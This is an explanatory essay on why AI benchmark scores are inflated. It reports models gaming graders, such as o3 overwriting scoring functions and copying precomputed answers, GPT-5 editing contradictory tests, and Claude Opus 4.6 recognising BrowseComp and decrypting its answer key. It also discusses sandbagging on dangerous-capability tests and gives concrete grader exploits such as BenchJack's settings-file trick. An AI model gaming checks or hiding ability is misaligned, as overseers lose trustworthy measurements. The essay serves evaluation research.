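Exploitation is unusually easy to notice in kernel tests because it can produce physically impossible results. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found the same behaviour in a wider range of programming and AI research tasks. Most of the examples come from OpenAI's o3.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast GPU kernel. Its program searched the running test for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. In another task, o3 changed the comparison so that any output counted as equal to the right one. In a third, it replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

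METR found that o3 gamed the test in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, METR's larger set of tasks, but in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On one RE-Bench task, o3 did so in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function there, but the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the cause is uncertain.

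Later writers have overstated these figures. Wang (2026), in *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem*, wrote that METR saw o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in over 30 percent of evaluation runs. METR's rates are for o3, and only the RE-Bench figure is that high. METR saw similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet but said it had not measured the overall frequency across models.

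METR may also have missed cases. It checked runs of an older Claude model in two ways, by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another AI model read the transcripts. Both methods found the same two cases, but two more were found only by the AI model and one only by inspecting scores.

People took the same tests, and METR paid them more for higher scores, but it knows of only one person who exploited a task the way the models did. People had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

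Misunderstanding does not explain all of the models' behaviour either. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the kernel task matched the user's intention, o3 answered no in all ten attempts. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so part of the problem may be that models and testers disagree about what a task allows.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted exploitation without judging each case. They changed the tests for ordinary programming tasks to contradict the instructions. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the altered test requires the answer 3. A correct program must fail, so any program that passes has violated the instructions.

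ImpossibleBench altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. One version changed a single expected answer to a wrong one. The other, called the conflicting version, kept the original test and added a second one that contradicted it. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with a single changed answer and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the contest problems with a single changed answer.

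Some models mostly edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote programs that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer only for that input. The Fortran compiler that searched for the word "DONGARRA" did the same, except that these models devised the special case during the test.

These percentages measure how often models cheat when they can't pass honestly, which is also when an exploit raises a benchmark score the most. In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution can pass, the model can read and edit the tests, and it gets up to ten attempts with feedback. The results therefore do not mean that 76 percent of GPT-5's ordinary SWE-bench passes were false.

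The behaviour also occurs outside programming and in models from more than one company. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight settings, some without any coding, and found that every model exploited the wording or scoring of tasks. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest rates.

### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing

Some graders can give wrong scores even when the AI system doesn't try to exploit them. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of requirements for tests in which an AI model carries out tasks with tools. According to the researchers' conference slides, more than half of the benchmarks they examined had implementation flaws.

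On tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a model could pass some tasks by doing nothing. For example, if the right response is to refuse a refund, the company's records should stay unchanged, and a model that never acts also leaves them unchanged. A model could pass some other tasks by listing every possible answer.

In April 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built an AI system to look for such flaws. Wang's post describes 45 working exploits in 13 benchmarks. WebArena, which tests whether a model can find information on websites, kept the correct answers to all 812 tasks in a file that the model could open. A Terminal-Bench task asked for fast code in the programming language C, but the grader checked only that the C functions existed and never ran them. A model could pass by submitting a dummy C file and doing the actual calculation in Python.

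Later that month, the group reported scoring 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks, about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). In May, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented an improved system called BenchJack, which found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench.

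BenchJack exploited SWE-bench Verified with nine lines of code. The grader adds the model's files to the project before it runs the tests, and the testing program automatically loads a certain settings file if it finds one. BenchJack supplied a version of this file that changed every test result to "passed". Across the ten benchmarks, the two most common causes of such exploits were graders that accepted results the model could alter, as here, and graders that shared an environment with the model.

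The Berkeley work proves that the graders were vulnerable, but not that published scores are false, since the researchers had told BenchJack to find exploits. A model trying to fix a bug may never look for an exploit. But at least one model did inflate its published score this way. IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model, was claimed to score 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. Wang's post reports that the model had copied the solution from the project's stored history in 24.4 percent of its runs. The corrected score was 76.2 percent. A drop of only 5 points suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without copying, so the share of runs with copying can be much larger than the effect on the score.

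### Can better graders and instructions fix the problem?

Much of this looks like faulty engineering. The WebArena answers should not have been where the model could read them, and a kernel benchmark should not leave its solution in memory. The instructions may also be at fault, since a programmer whose manager demands that all tests pass might well tamper with a broken test.

The experiments on ImpossibleBench give this view considerable support. Zhong and colleagues compared loosely worded prompts with a strict one, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. They also tried giving models a way to end the task and call for human help. The table shows how often models passed the conflicting version of the test:

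| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt, contest problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt, contest problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to call for help, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to call for help, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems but made little difference on SWE-bench. Giving models the option to call for help worked well for both OpenAI models but much less so for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing for the models Zhong and colleagues tried, but it lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

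METR's results are less encouraging. Telling o3 to solve one RE-Bench task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned to exploit the grader in most attempts. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to exploit the grader in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that this scenario was somewhat contrived and that o3 might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

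The difference may be because METR's instructions only prohibited something, while the most effective changes in ImpossibleBench gave the model an acceptable alternative to passing. A replication by one engineer suggests that wording matters too. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* reports that o3 exploited the grader in 10 of 10 runs. Clearer instructions didn't help, but an instruction describing the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10. Ten runs is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

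Repairing the graders also works up to a point. Wang and colleagues had an AI agent patch each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of patching brought those four below 10 percent, and WebArena and OSWorld to zero. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after their patch. Wang and colleagues blame risky basic designs, such as running the model and the grader in the same process, and conclude that only a redesign can correct them.

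Benchmark operators can probably prevent most exploitation by keeping the grader out of the model's reach from the start. But this does not make the model less likely to exploit other graders it can reach. A company that uses the model for its own programming rarely has a grader as well protected as a good benchmark's, so it will see exploitation that no longer appears on the benchmark.

Developers could instead train models not to exploit graders, by lowering the reward whenever a monitor catches a model doing so. METR warns that this may teach models to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and cites OpenAI research in which this happened. It prefers correcting the scoring code. It also wrote that if the blatant cases disappeared, it would have to look more carefully to see whether models had stopped cheating.

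### A model that recognised its test

Drivers and phones recognised benchmarks from a list of names that engineers had given them. A language model can recognise a benchmark without a list, because it may have read about it in training or notice that a question looks artificial. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness.

The clearest case occurred in early 2026, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which the model "independently hypothesized that it was being evaluated", worked out which benchmark it was taking, and then found and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic knew of no earlier case in which a model that only suspected it was being tested went on to identify the benchmark and decrypt the answers.

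The makers of BrowseComp had encrypted the answers to keep them out of search results and training data. But the means of decrypting them were public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. So the encryption could not stop a model that looked for the key. It also did not prevent ordinary contamination, because some answers had leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on the programming site GitHub.

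In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, Anthropic reports 11 problems in which the answer came from benchmark material. The model had identified the test in two of these, or 0.16 percent of the benchmark's 1,266 problems. The true rate of recognition could be much higher, because Anthropic was looking for answers taken from benchmark material and would not have counted a run in which the model recognised BrowseComp and then searched honestly.

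In the updated system card for Opus 4.6, the document that accompanies the model's release, Anthropic reports that it blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 problems. The model still got eight right, so its score fell by only 3 problems in 1,266, or 0.24 percentage points, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

Renaming the benchmark, as UL did to catch the phones, would not have worked here because the questions did not contain BrowseComp's name. Opus 4.6 treated them as a possible test partly because of their unusual structure. A model might do the same with new questions of this kind, but it could not find an answer key that nobody had published.

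Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour when there is no answer key to find. The engineer who replicated METR's experiment saw signs that o3 was aware of being evaluated. METR suggested that models might treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, tests may overstate how often models cheat in ordinary use, though they would understate it for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

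### When a low score is the goal

Developers also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. If a model does well on such a test, its developer may have to add safeguards, restrict access or delay the release. These measures cost money, so developers have a commercial incentive to get a low score. A model could also learn during training that it fares better when it appears harmless, and then perform below its ability on tests it recognises.

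Graphics cards that ran more slowly during the stress test FurMark are a mild precedent. Anyone who used FurMark to measure a card's full speed would have underestimated it.

The methods for catching inflated scores help little when a model holds back on a test. An investigator can look for results that are too good, and for GPU kernels can calculate the fastest possible time. There is no comparable lower limit, because a processor can always run more slowly and a model can always give a worse answer. If the grader is sound, a pass shows that the model has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, since the model may lack the ability, may have held back, or may have been tested with a poor harness.

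The last of these requires no bad intent. The Soofi team's first harness made its model look far worse at mathematics than it was by cutting off answers too early. A developer has a strong reason to track down such a mistake when it lowers a leaderboard score, but less reason to question it on a test for dangerous abilities, where a low score would be reassuring.

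## How large is the inflation in AI scores, and do they still track real ability?

The complaint that AI scores are inflated can mean three things. A model's score may be higher than its ability justifies. A ranking may be wrong, so that the top model is not the best one. Or scores may rise from year to year while the models get no better. Each can be true without the others. If three models should score 50, 60 and 70 percent and each scores 10 points too high, the ranking is still right. If scores were also 10 points too high a year earlier, the measured progress is right too.

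### Writing the test again

Glaeser's near-copies of eqntott showed which compilers were tuned to that one program. Researchers test AI models in the same way by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as a benchmark's and comparing a model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much worse on the new questions, part of its original score is probably specific to the benchmark's own questions.

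The best-known example is GSM1k, presented in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). It imitates GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For each new problem, a writer at the data company Scale AI looked at three GSM8k problems and wrote one that needed about as many steps, without help from any AI model. Other people then solved it without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded it if their answer differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and the later checks.

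The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two older models whose training data predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did consistently worse, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

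Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. They favour this over the possibility that the leading developers filtered their data better, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and can solve a share p of the others. Its score is

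c + (1 − c) × p = p + c × (1 − p)

so memorising adds c × (1 − p). If the model has memorised half the answers, the effect is:

| Share the model can solve by itself | Score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |

By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95 percent on GSM8k. They could have memorised half of it and gained only two or three points, so their small drops don't prove that their training data were clean. On a harder benchmark, memorising half the questions would have raised their scores much more.

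Memorisation explained only part of the drops in score. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops was fairly unlikely to reproduce the text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its artificial training data contained the reasoning behind GSM8k's solutions but not the questions.

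### Leaked questions in recent models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examines four base models, which have completed the first and longest stage of training but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved questions and one unsolved question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out further test questions word for word, with the correct answers, though none of these had been in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced a typo, "examble", from the programming benchmark HumanEval.

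ERNIE wrote out 96 percent of HumanEval's problems with their official solutions, and 80 percent of GSM8k's. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base the figures were 9 percent and under 1 percent. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.2 | 68.6 |
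| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The leaks are certain, but the recalculation overcorrects, because a model could have solved some leaked questions anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 percent to under 4, which can't be a fair measure of its programming ability. If ERNIE could have solved 80 percent of the leaked questions by itself, the leaks added only 3.3 of the 16.6 points. On the other hand, the method misses reworded questions and any that a model has learned but didn't write out.

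Researchers can directly measure how much a leaked test inflates scores by deliberately adding it to a model's training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the MATH mathematics benchmark to the training data of small models. A single copy raised performance beyond what the paper's estimated trend predicts for unlimited training on clean data. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, so the size of the effect may be different in leading models.

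### Small changes to familiar tasks

Later training can also fit a model to a benchmark. DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, should be hard to contaminate because, according to Epoch AI, its makers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects that the tasks involve. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, and adapts the grader to match.

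*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent between the two versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These are drops of about 13 and 16 points, or about 12 and 14 tasks. They suggest that the models had become better at DeepSWE than at programming tasks like it, possibly through training on similar material.

The same researchers looked for more direct signs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. While working on 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. Its predecessor did so on only 1. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the newer model for its instructions on that task, it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

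That example alone is not conclusive, since music textbooks also give standard ranges for the four voices. But when Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, changed a task file to contradict a hidden rule, the model still followed the hidden rule, which a lucky guess is unlikely to explain. None of this shows how many points the knowledge added to the model's score.

### Were the new questions just harder?

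Models may also score lower on new questions because those questions are harder. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes this point about programming benchmarks, where a newer test also has different tasks. In the tasks that *SWE-Touch* (2026) used, the official solution changes an average of 13 lines in SWE-bench Verified, 361 in SWE-Bench Pro and 730 in DeepSWE, so a model could score lower on DeepSWE than on Verified without having memorised anything.

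Altered questions have the same problem. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites an experiment in which adding one irrelevant clause to a mathematics question lowered scores by up to 65 percent. The drop reveals a real weakness, but a distracting clause makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

To separate inflation from the extra difficulty of new questions, testers need a control. Suppose a model's score falls by 15 points on the new questions, while the score of a model that can't have seen either set falls by 9. Extra difficulty then accounts for about 9 of the 15 points, and only the other 6 look like inflation. GSM1k had human solvers and two older models as controls. The rerun of MaxxBench reports no controls, so its drops of 13 and 16 points may be partly due to harder questions.

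Another approach is to test models only on problems that appeared after their training. LiveCodeBench dates its programming contest problems so that this can be done. *SWE-rebench* (2025) continually collects new bugs from open-source projects. It compared models' results on these bugs with their results on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that some of the SWE-bench Verified results might be inflated. Models can't have memorised the answers to new bugs, but the new bugs may be harder than the old ones, which could also lower scores.

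Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, avoided new questions altogether. They removed the contaminated tasks from an existing benchmark and recalculated the scores, which requires knowing what a model has seen. Their method has two steps:

1. Find out whether the model trained on a software project by having it complete fragments of code that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess. If a model gets 10 percent of such fragments right for projects it has never seen, it has only about a 1 percent chance of getting 6 or more out of 20. A higher count is therefore good evidence that it has seen the project.
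2. Check whether the official fix was in the project's code when the model's training data ended.

On three open models with known training data, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 10 percent of clean tasks as contaminated. Without the contaminated tasks, the success rates of the ten leading entries on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth, equivalent to a drop from 50 percent to below 40 percent. The remaining tasks could be harder than the ones removed, but comparing only medium-difficulty tasks limits that difference.

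Wu and colleagues also found that the effect shrank from 40 percent for 2023 systems to 5 percent for 2025 systems. The formula predicts a decline like this, because a memorised answer adds less when a model can solve more tasks by itself.

Private test sets prevent leaks but don't directly measure inflation. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from companies. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, passed 38.8 percent of its attempts, far below the scores on public benchmarks. But the set has only ten tasks, and nobody knows how the model would do on public tasks of the same difficulty.

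### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard programming test for AI models for about a year and a half. The original SWE-bench came out in 2023. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported in one of 12 open-source projects on GitHub and a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies hidden tests, some of which check that the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works.

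Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers checking each task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of those 500 still had flaws.

The projects and their fixes were public, a weakness in the design that filtering for quality could not remove. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises two early warnings about the SWE-bench tasks. In one study, the issue report or its comments already contained the solution in a third of the successful cases. In another, models named the files that needed fixing up to 76 percent of the time, compared with up to 53 percent for projects outside the benchmark.

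In 2025 users discovered a more direct leak. The task environments contained each project's change history, and the code meant to remove later changes had missed some. A model could therefore look up the official fix and copy it. Members of the SWE-bench team called this an ordinary bug and patched it. One of them said it seemed to affect only recent models, perhaps because they had learned to exploit graders in training. IQuest-Coder-V1 had copied fixes this way, and its published score had to be corrected.

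In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

| Flaw | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 49 |
| The tests check for functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 |
| Other | 7 |

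One test, for example, checks for a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score 83.6 percent, and the best published score had already reached 80.9 percent. The surest way to exceed 83.6 percent was to know what the hidden tests required. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 using such knowledge. A task in the web framework Django required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If all 31 solutions depended on prior knowledge, they inflated its score by 6.2 points.

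OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least one official fix, and Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it, stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had something to gain from criticizing the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history. But the audit also found exposure in OpenAI's own model, and anyone can check the published examples. The evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks is strong. OpenAI also claimed that improvements in the score no longer reflected meaningful improvements in ability, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because OpenAI did not measure how much of each score came from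 exposure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a newer set with larger tasks and, in OpenAI's tests, fewer signs of contamination. In July 2026 it withdrew that advice too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Engineers marked 249 of the 731 as broken. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the main problem was that the tests were too lax, which makes a task easier. Roughly another quarter of the benchmark had flaws that should mostly make correct solutions fail.

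A model that failed all of these would score at most about 75 percent. The best model scored 80.3 percent, so it must have passed some of them, whether by luck, sensible guesses about what the tests required, or contamination.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE's graders check what the software does rather than how the code is written, which addresses the main flaw in both predecessors. The MaxxBench results suggest that developers may already be fitting their models to DeepSWE.

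### Do high scores carry over to real work?

Even a score free of leaks may be a poor guide to useful work. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, review 296 AI-written fixes. To see how strict they were, METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and they accepted only 68 percent of the human ones.

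To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. The adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score on average. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, because the fixes were badly written, broke other code, or did not solve the problem.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a fix after a reviewer objects. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study does show that passing the tests is an easier standard than acceptance by a reviewer, so anyone who equates the two will overestimate how much of the work a model can finish alone.

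Benchmarks also usually start each task from clean, human-written code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of three tasks in the same project. The models' success rate on later tasks was 5.6 points lower when they had to build on their own earlier changes instead of the developers'. The difference was 14 points when all the earlier tests also had to keep passing.

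The gap was wider still in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models. Such models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

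With so few completions, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction. People with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, and a combined analysis suggests they were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benchmark scores could still be accurate, because a biology benchmark measures what the model can answer, while the trial measured what beginners could do with the answers, which also depends on asking the right questions and on manual skill. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

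### Problems without an answer key

In 2026, AI models solved many problems that nobody had solved before. Their training data could not have contained the solutions, so memorised answers cannot be the only source of their high scores. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis that djbinder published on LessWrong in December 2026, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

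The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a slightly different case. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so a model could have read his argument. But nobody had written a complete proof in a formal language that a computer could check, with every step spelled out, until Anthropic published one in September 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker is also a far better grader than those most benchmarks use, because it rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier ones.

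These results prove that the ability is real, but a reader can't use them to determine whether a particular model's score of 80 percent should have been 70. They are also successes that people chose to publish, and a list of solved problems leaves out how many attempts failed.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

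Benchmarks consist largely of tasks that are easy to verify, because a grader has to mark them automatically. Developers can use the same kind of automatic marking to train their models, so models are likely to improve fastest at the sort of task that benchmarks contain. Even a score obtained without cheating can therefore exaggerate how good a model is at other work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can also understate ability, since they usually allow a model little time and a small budget.

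### Which of the three claims holds up?

There is strong evidence that some scores are inflated, but the amount varies too much for any standard correction. Among the four base models alone, the maximum possible gain from the detected leaks ranged from 1.3 to 16.6 points.

The evidence that rankings are wrong is weaker and depends on how close the models are. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k, so their high ranks were probably undeserved. ERNIE's case is less clear, because it falls from first place to last if its leaked questions are counted as wrong, but stays first if it could have solved more than about 70 percent of them by itself. On MaxxBench, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash although both lost many points.

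A benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives a wider comparison. Its FrontierCode tasks use criteria that experienced maintainers wrote to judge whether they would accept the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old version and on a new one with larger tasks:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
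| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The first two models kept their places, while SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The old version had put the four models below the top two within 3 points of one another, so it was never a good basis for ranking them. It also made those four look close to GPT-6 Astra, which led them by at least 14 points on the new version. Either they had gained more than Astra from tuning to the old tasks, or they are worse at large ones. Either way, a buyer with large projects would have been wrong to treat the six as nearly equal.

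The claim that progress is illusory has the weakest support. The solved mathematical problems directly contradict it. In programming, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 57 points in eight months, more than three times the larger of the two drops on MaxxBench. This comparison is rough because nobody has measured the inflation on SWE-Bench Pro, but it would have to be far larger than the inflation on DeepSWE to explain the whole rise.

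Progress may still be slower than the scores suggest. In METR's study, the share of fixes that maintainers would accept rose over time, but by about 10 percentage points a year less than the SWE-bench score. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

We know the least about open-ended work, where a verdict such as "rejected" can hide improvement. In *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher gave 12 models from a three-year period the same task of reproducing a piece of research. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that an automatic check would have had nothing to grade. Later models came steadily closer, and this improvement began years before any model produced a useful result.

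## Which of SPEC's remedies would work for AI evaluation?

SPEC never stopped companies from tuning for its benchmarks, but over three decades it adopted rules that limit how far tuning can distort a score and let readers see how a company obtained it. AI evaluators could copy some of these rules almost unchanged, such as requiring common settings and publicly marking results that break the rules. Others would work badly for AI because they depend on outsiders being able to inspect the product.

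### Common settings

In 1993 SPEC still let testers choose compiler settings separately for each program. One vendor compiled a single program from the SPEC92 floating-point suite with 18 settings, and used a different combination for each of the 20 programs in the two suites. Its rivals also chose settings for each program. Most customers had neither the time nor the knowledge to do this, so they switched on a high general level of optimisation.

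Some of the settings told the compiler to make risky assumptions, such as that two variables never refer to the same place in memory. A program that breaks this assumption can crash or give wrong answers. Vendors whose processors handled 8-byte numbers faster than 4-byte ones also converted the benchmarks' data to the larger format. A customer who did the same with large tables might have had to buy more memory. John Mashey compared these practices to testing an ordinary car with a racing driver and rocket fuel.

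As vendors could point out, SPEC distributes source code so that a good compiler earns credit. But the scores didn't show whether a product was fast with ordinary settings or only after long hand-tuning, and customers cared about the difference.

In 1994 SPEC introduced a second, "baseline" score with restricted settings. SPEC called the new rules an attempt to keep vendors from using "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" on a general benchmark. The rules had little effect at first, because SPEC dropped its plan to make vendors publish the baseline score. Tech Monitor reported that by the end of the year, an industry newsletter had not come across one vendor that quoted the score in press releases.

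SPEC made the baseline compulsory with the 1995 suites. According to SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks*, testers could use at most four compiler options, not counting any that a program needed in order to run. SPEC admitted that the number was arbitrary. Case (1995) adds in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92* that testers had to use the same options, in the same order, for every program in a suite. The 2026 rules no longer limit the number of options, but they still require a base score and leave the peak score optional.

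Reporting both base and peak scores makes some tuning visible. In June 2001, readers could see from the gap between Sun's base and peak results for art that the higher score depended on special tuning. By November, the base settings produced the full gain too, so readers could no longer see this. The baseline rule restricts the person who runs the test, but a compiler writer can still build the trick into the base settings.

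AI developers could publish a base and a peak score too. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4 percent in Anthropic's own tool, and both numbers are useful if readers know which is which. But prescribing one harness for everyone would go further than SPEC does, and could be unfair. Soofi S, for example, looked hopeless at mathematics in a harness that cut its answers short. SPEC lets each vendor pick its own compiler and settings, as long as it keeps them the same throughout. The closest AI equivalent would look like this:

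| | SPEC base score | Possible AI base score |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the settings | The vendor | The developer |
| What stays the same | Compiler and settings for each language in a suite | Model version, harness and general prompt for all reported benchmarks |
| What the rules exclude | Unsafe assumptions, measurements from trial runs | Prompts, examples or tools made for one benchmark |
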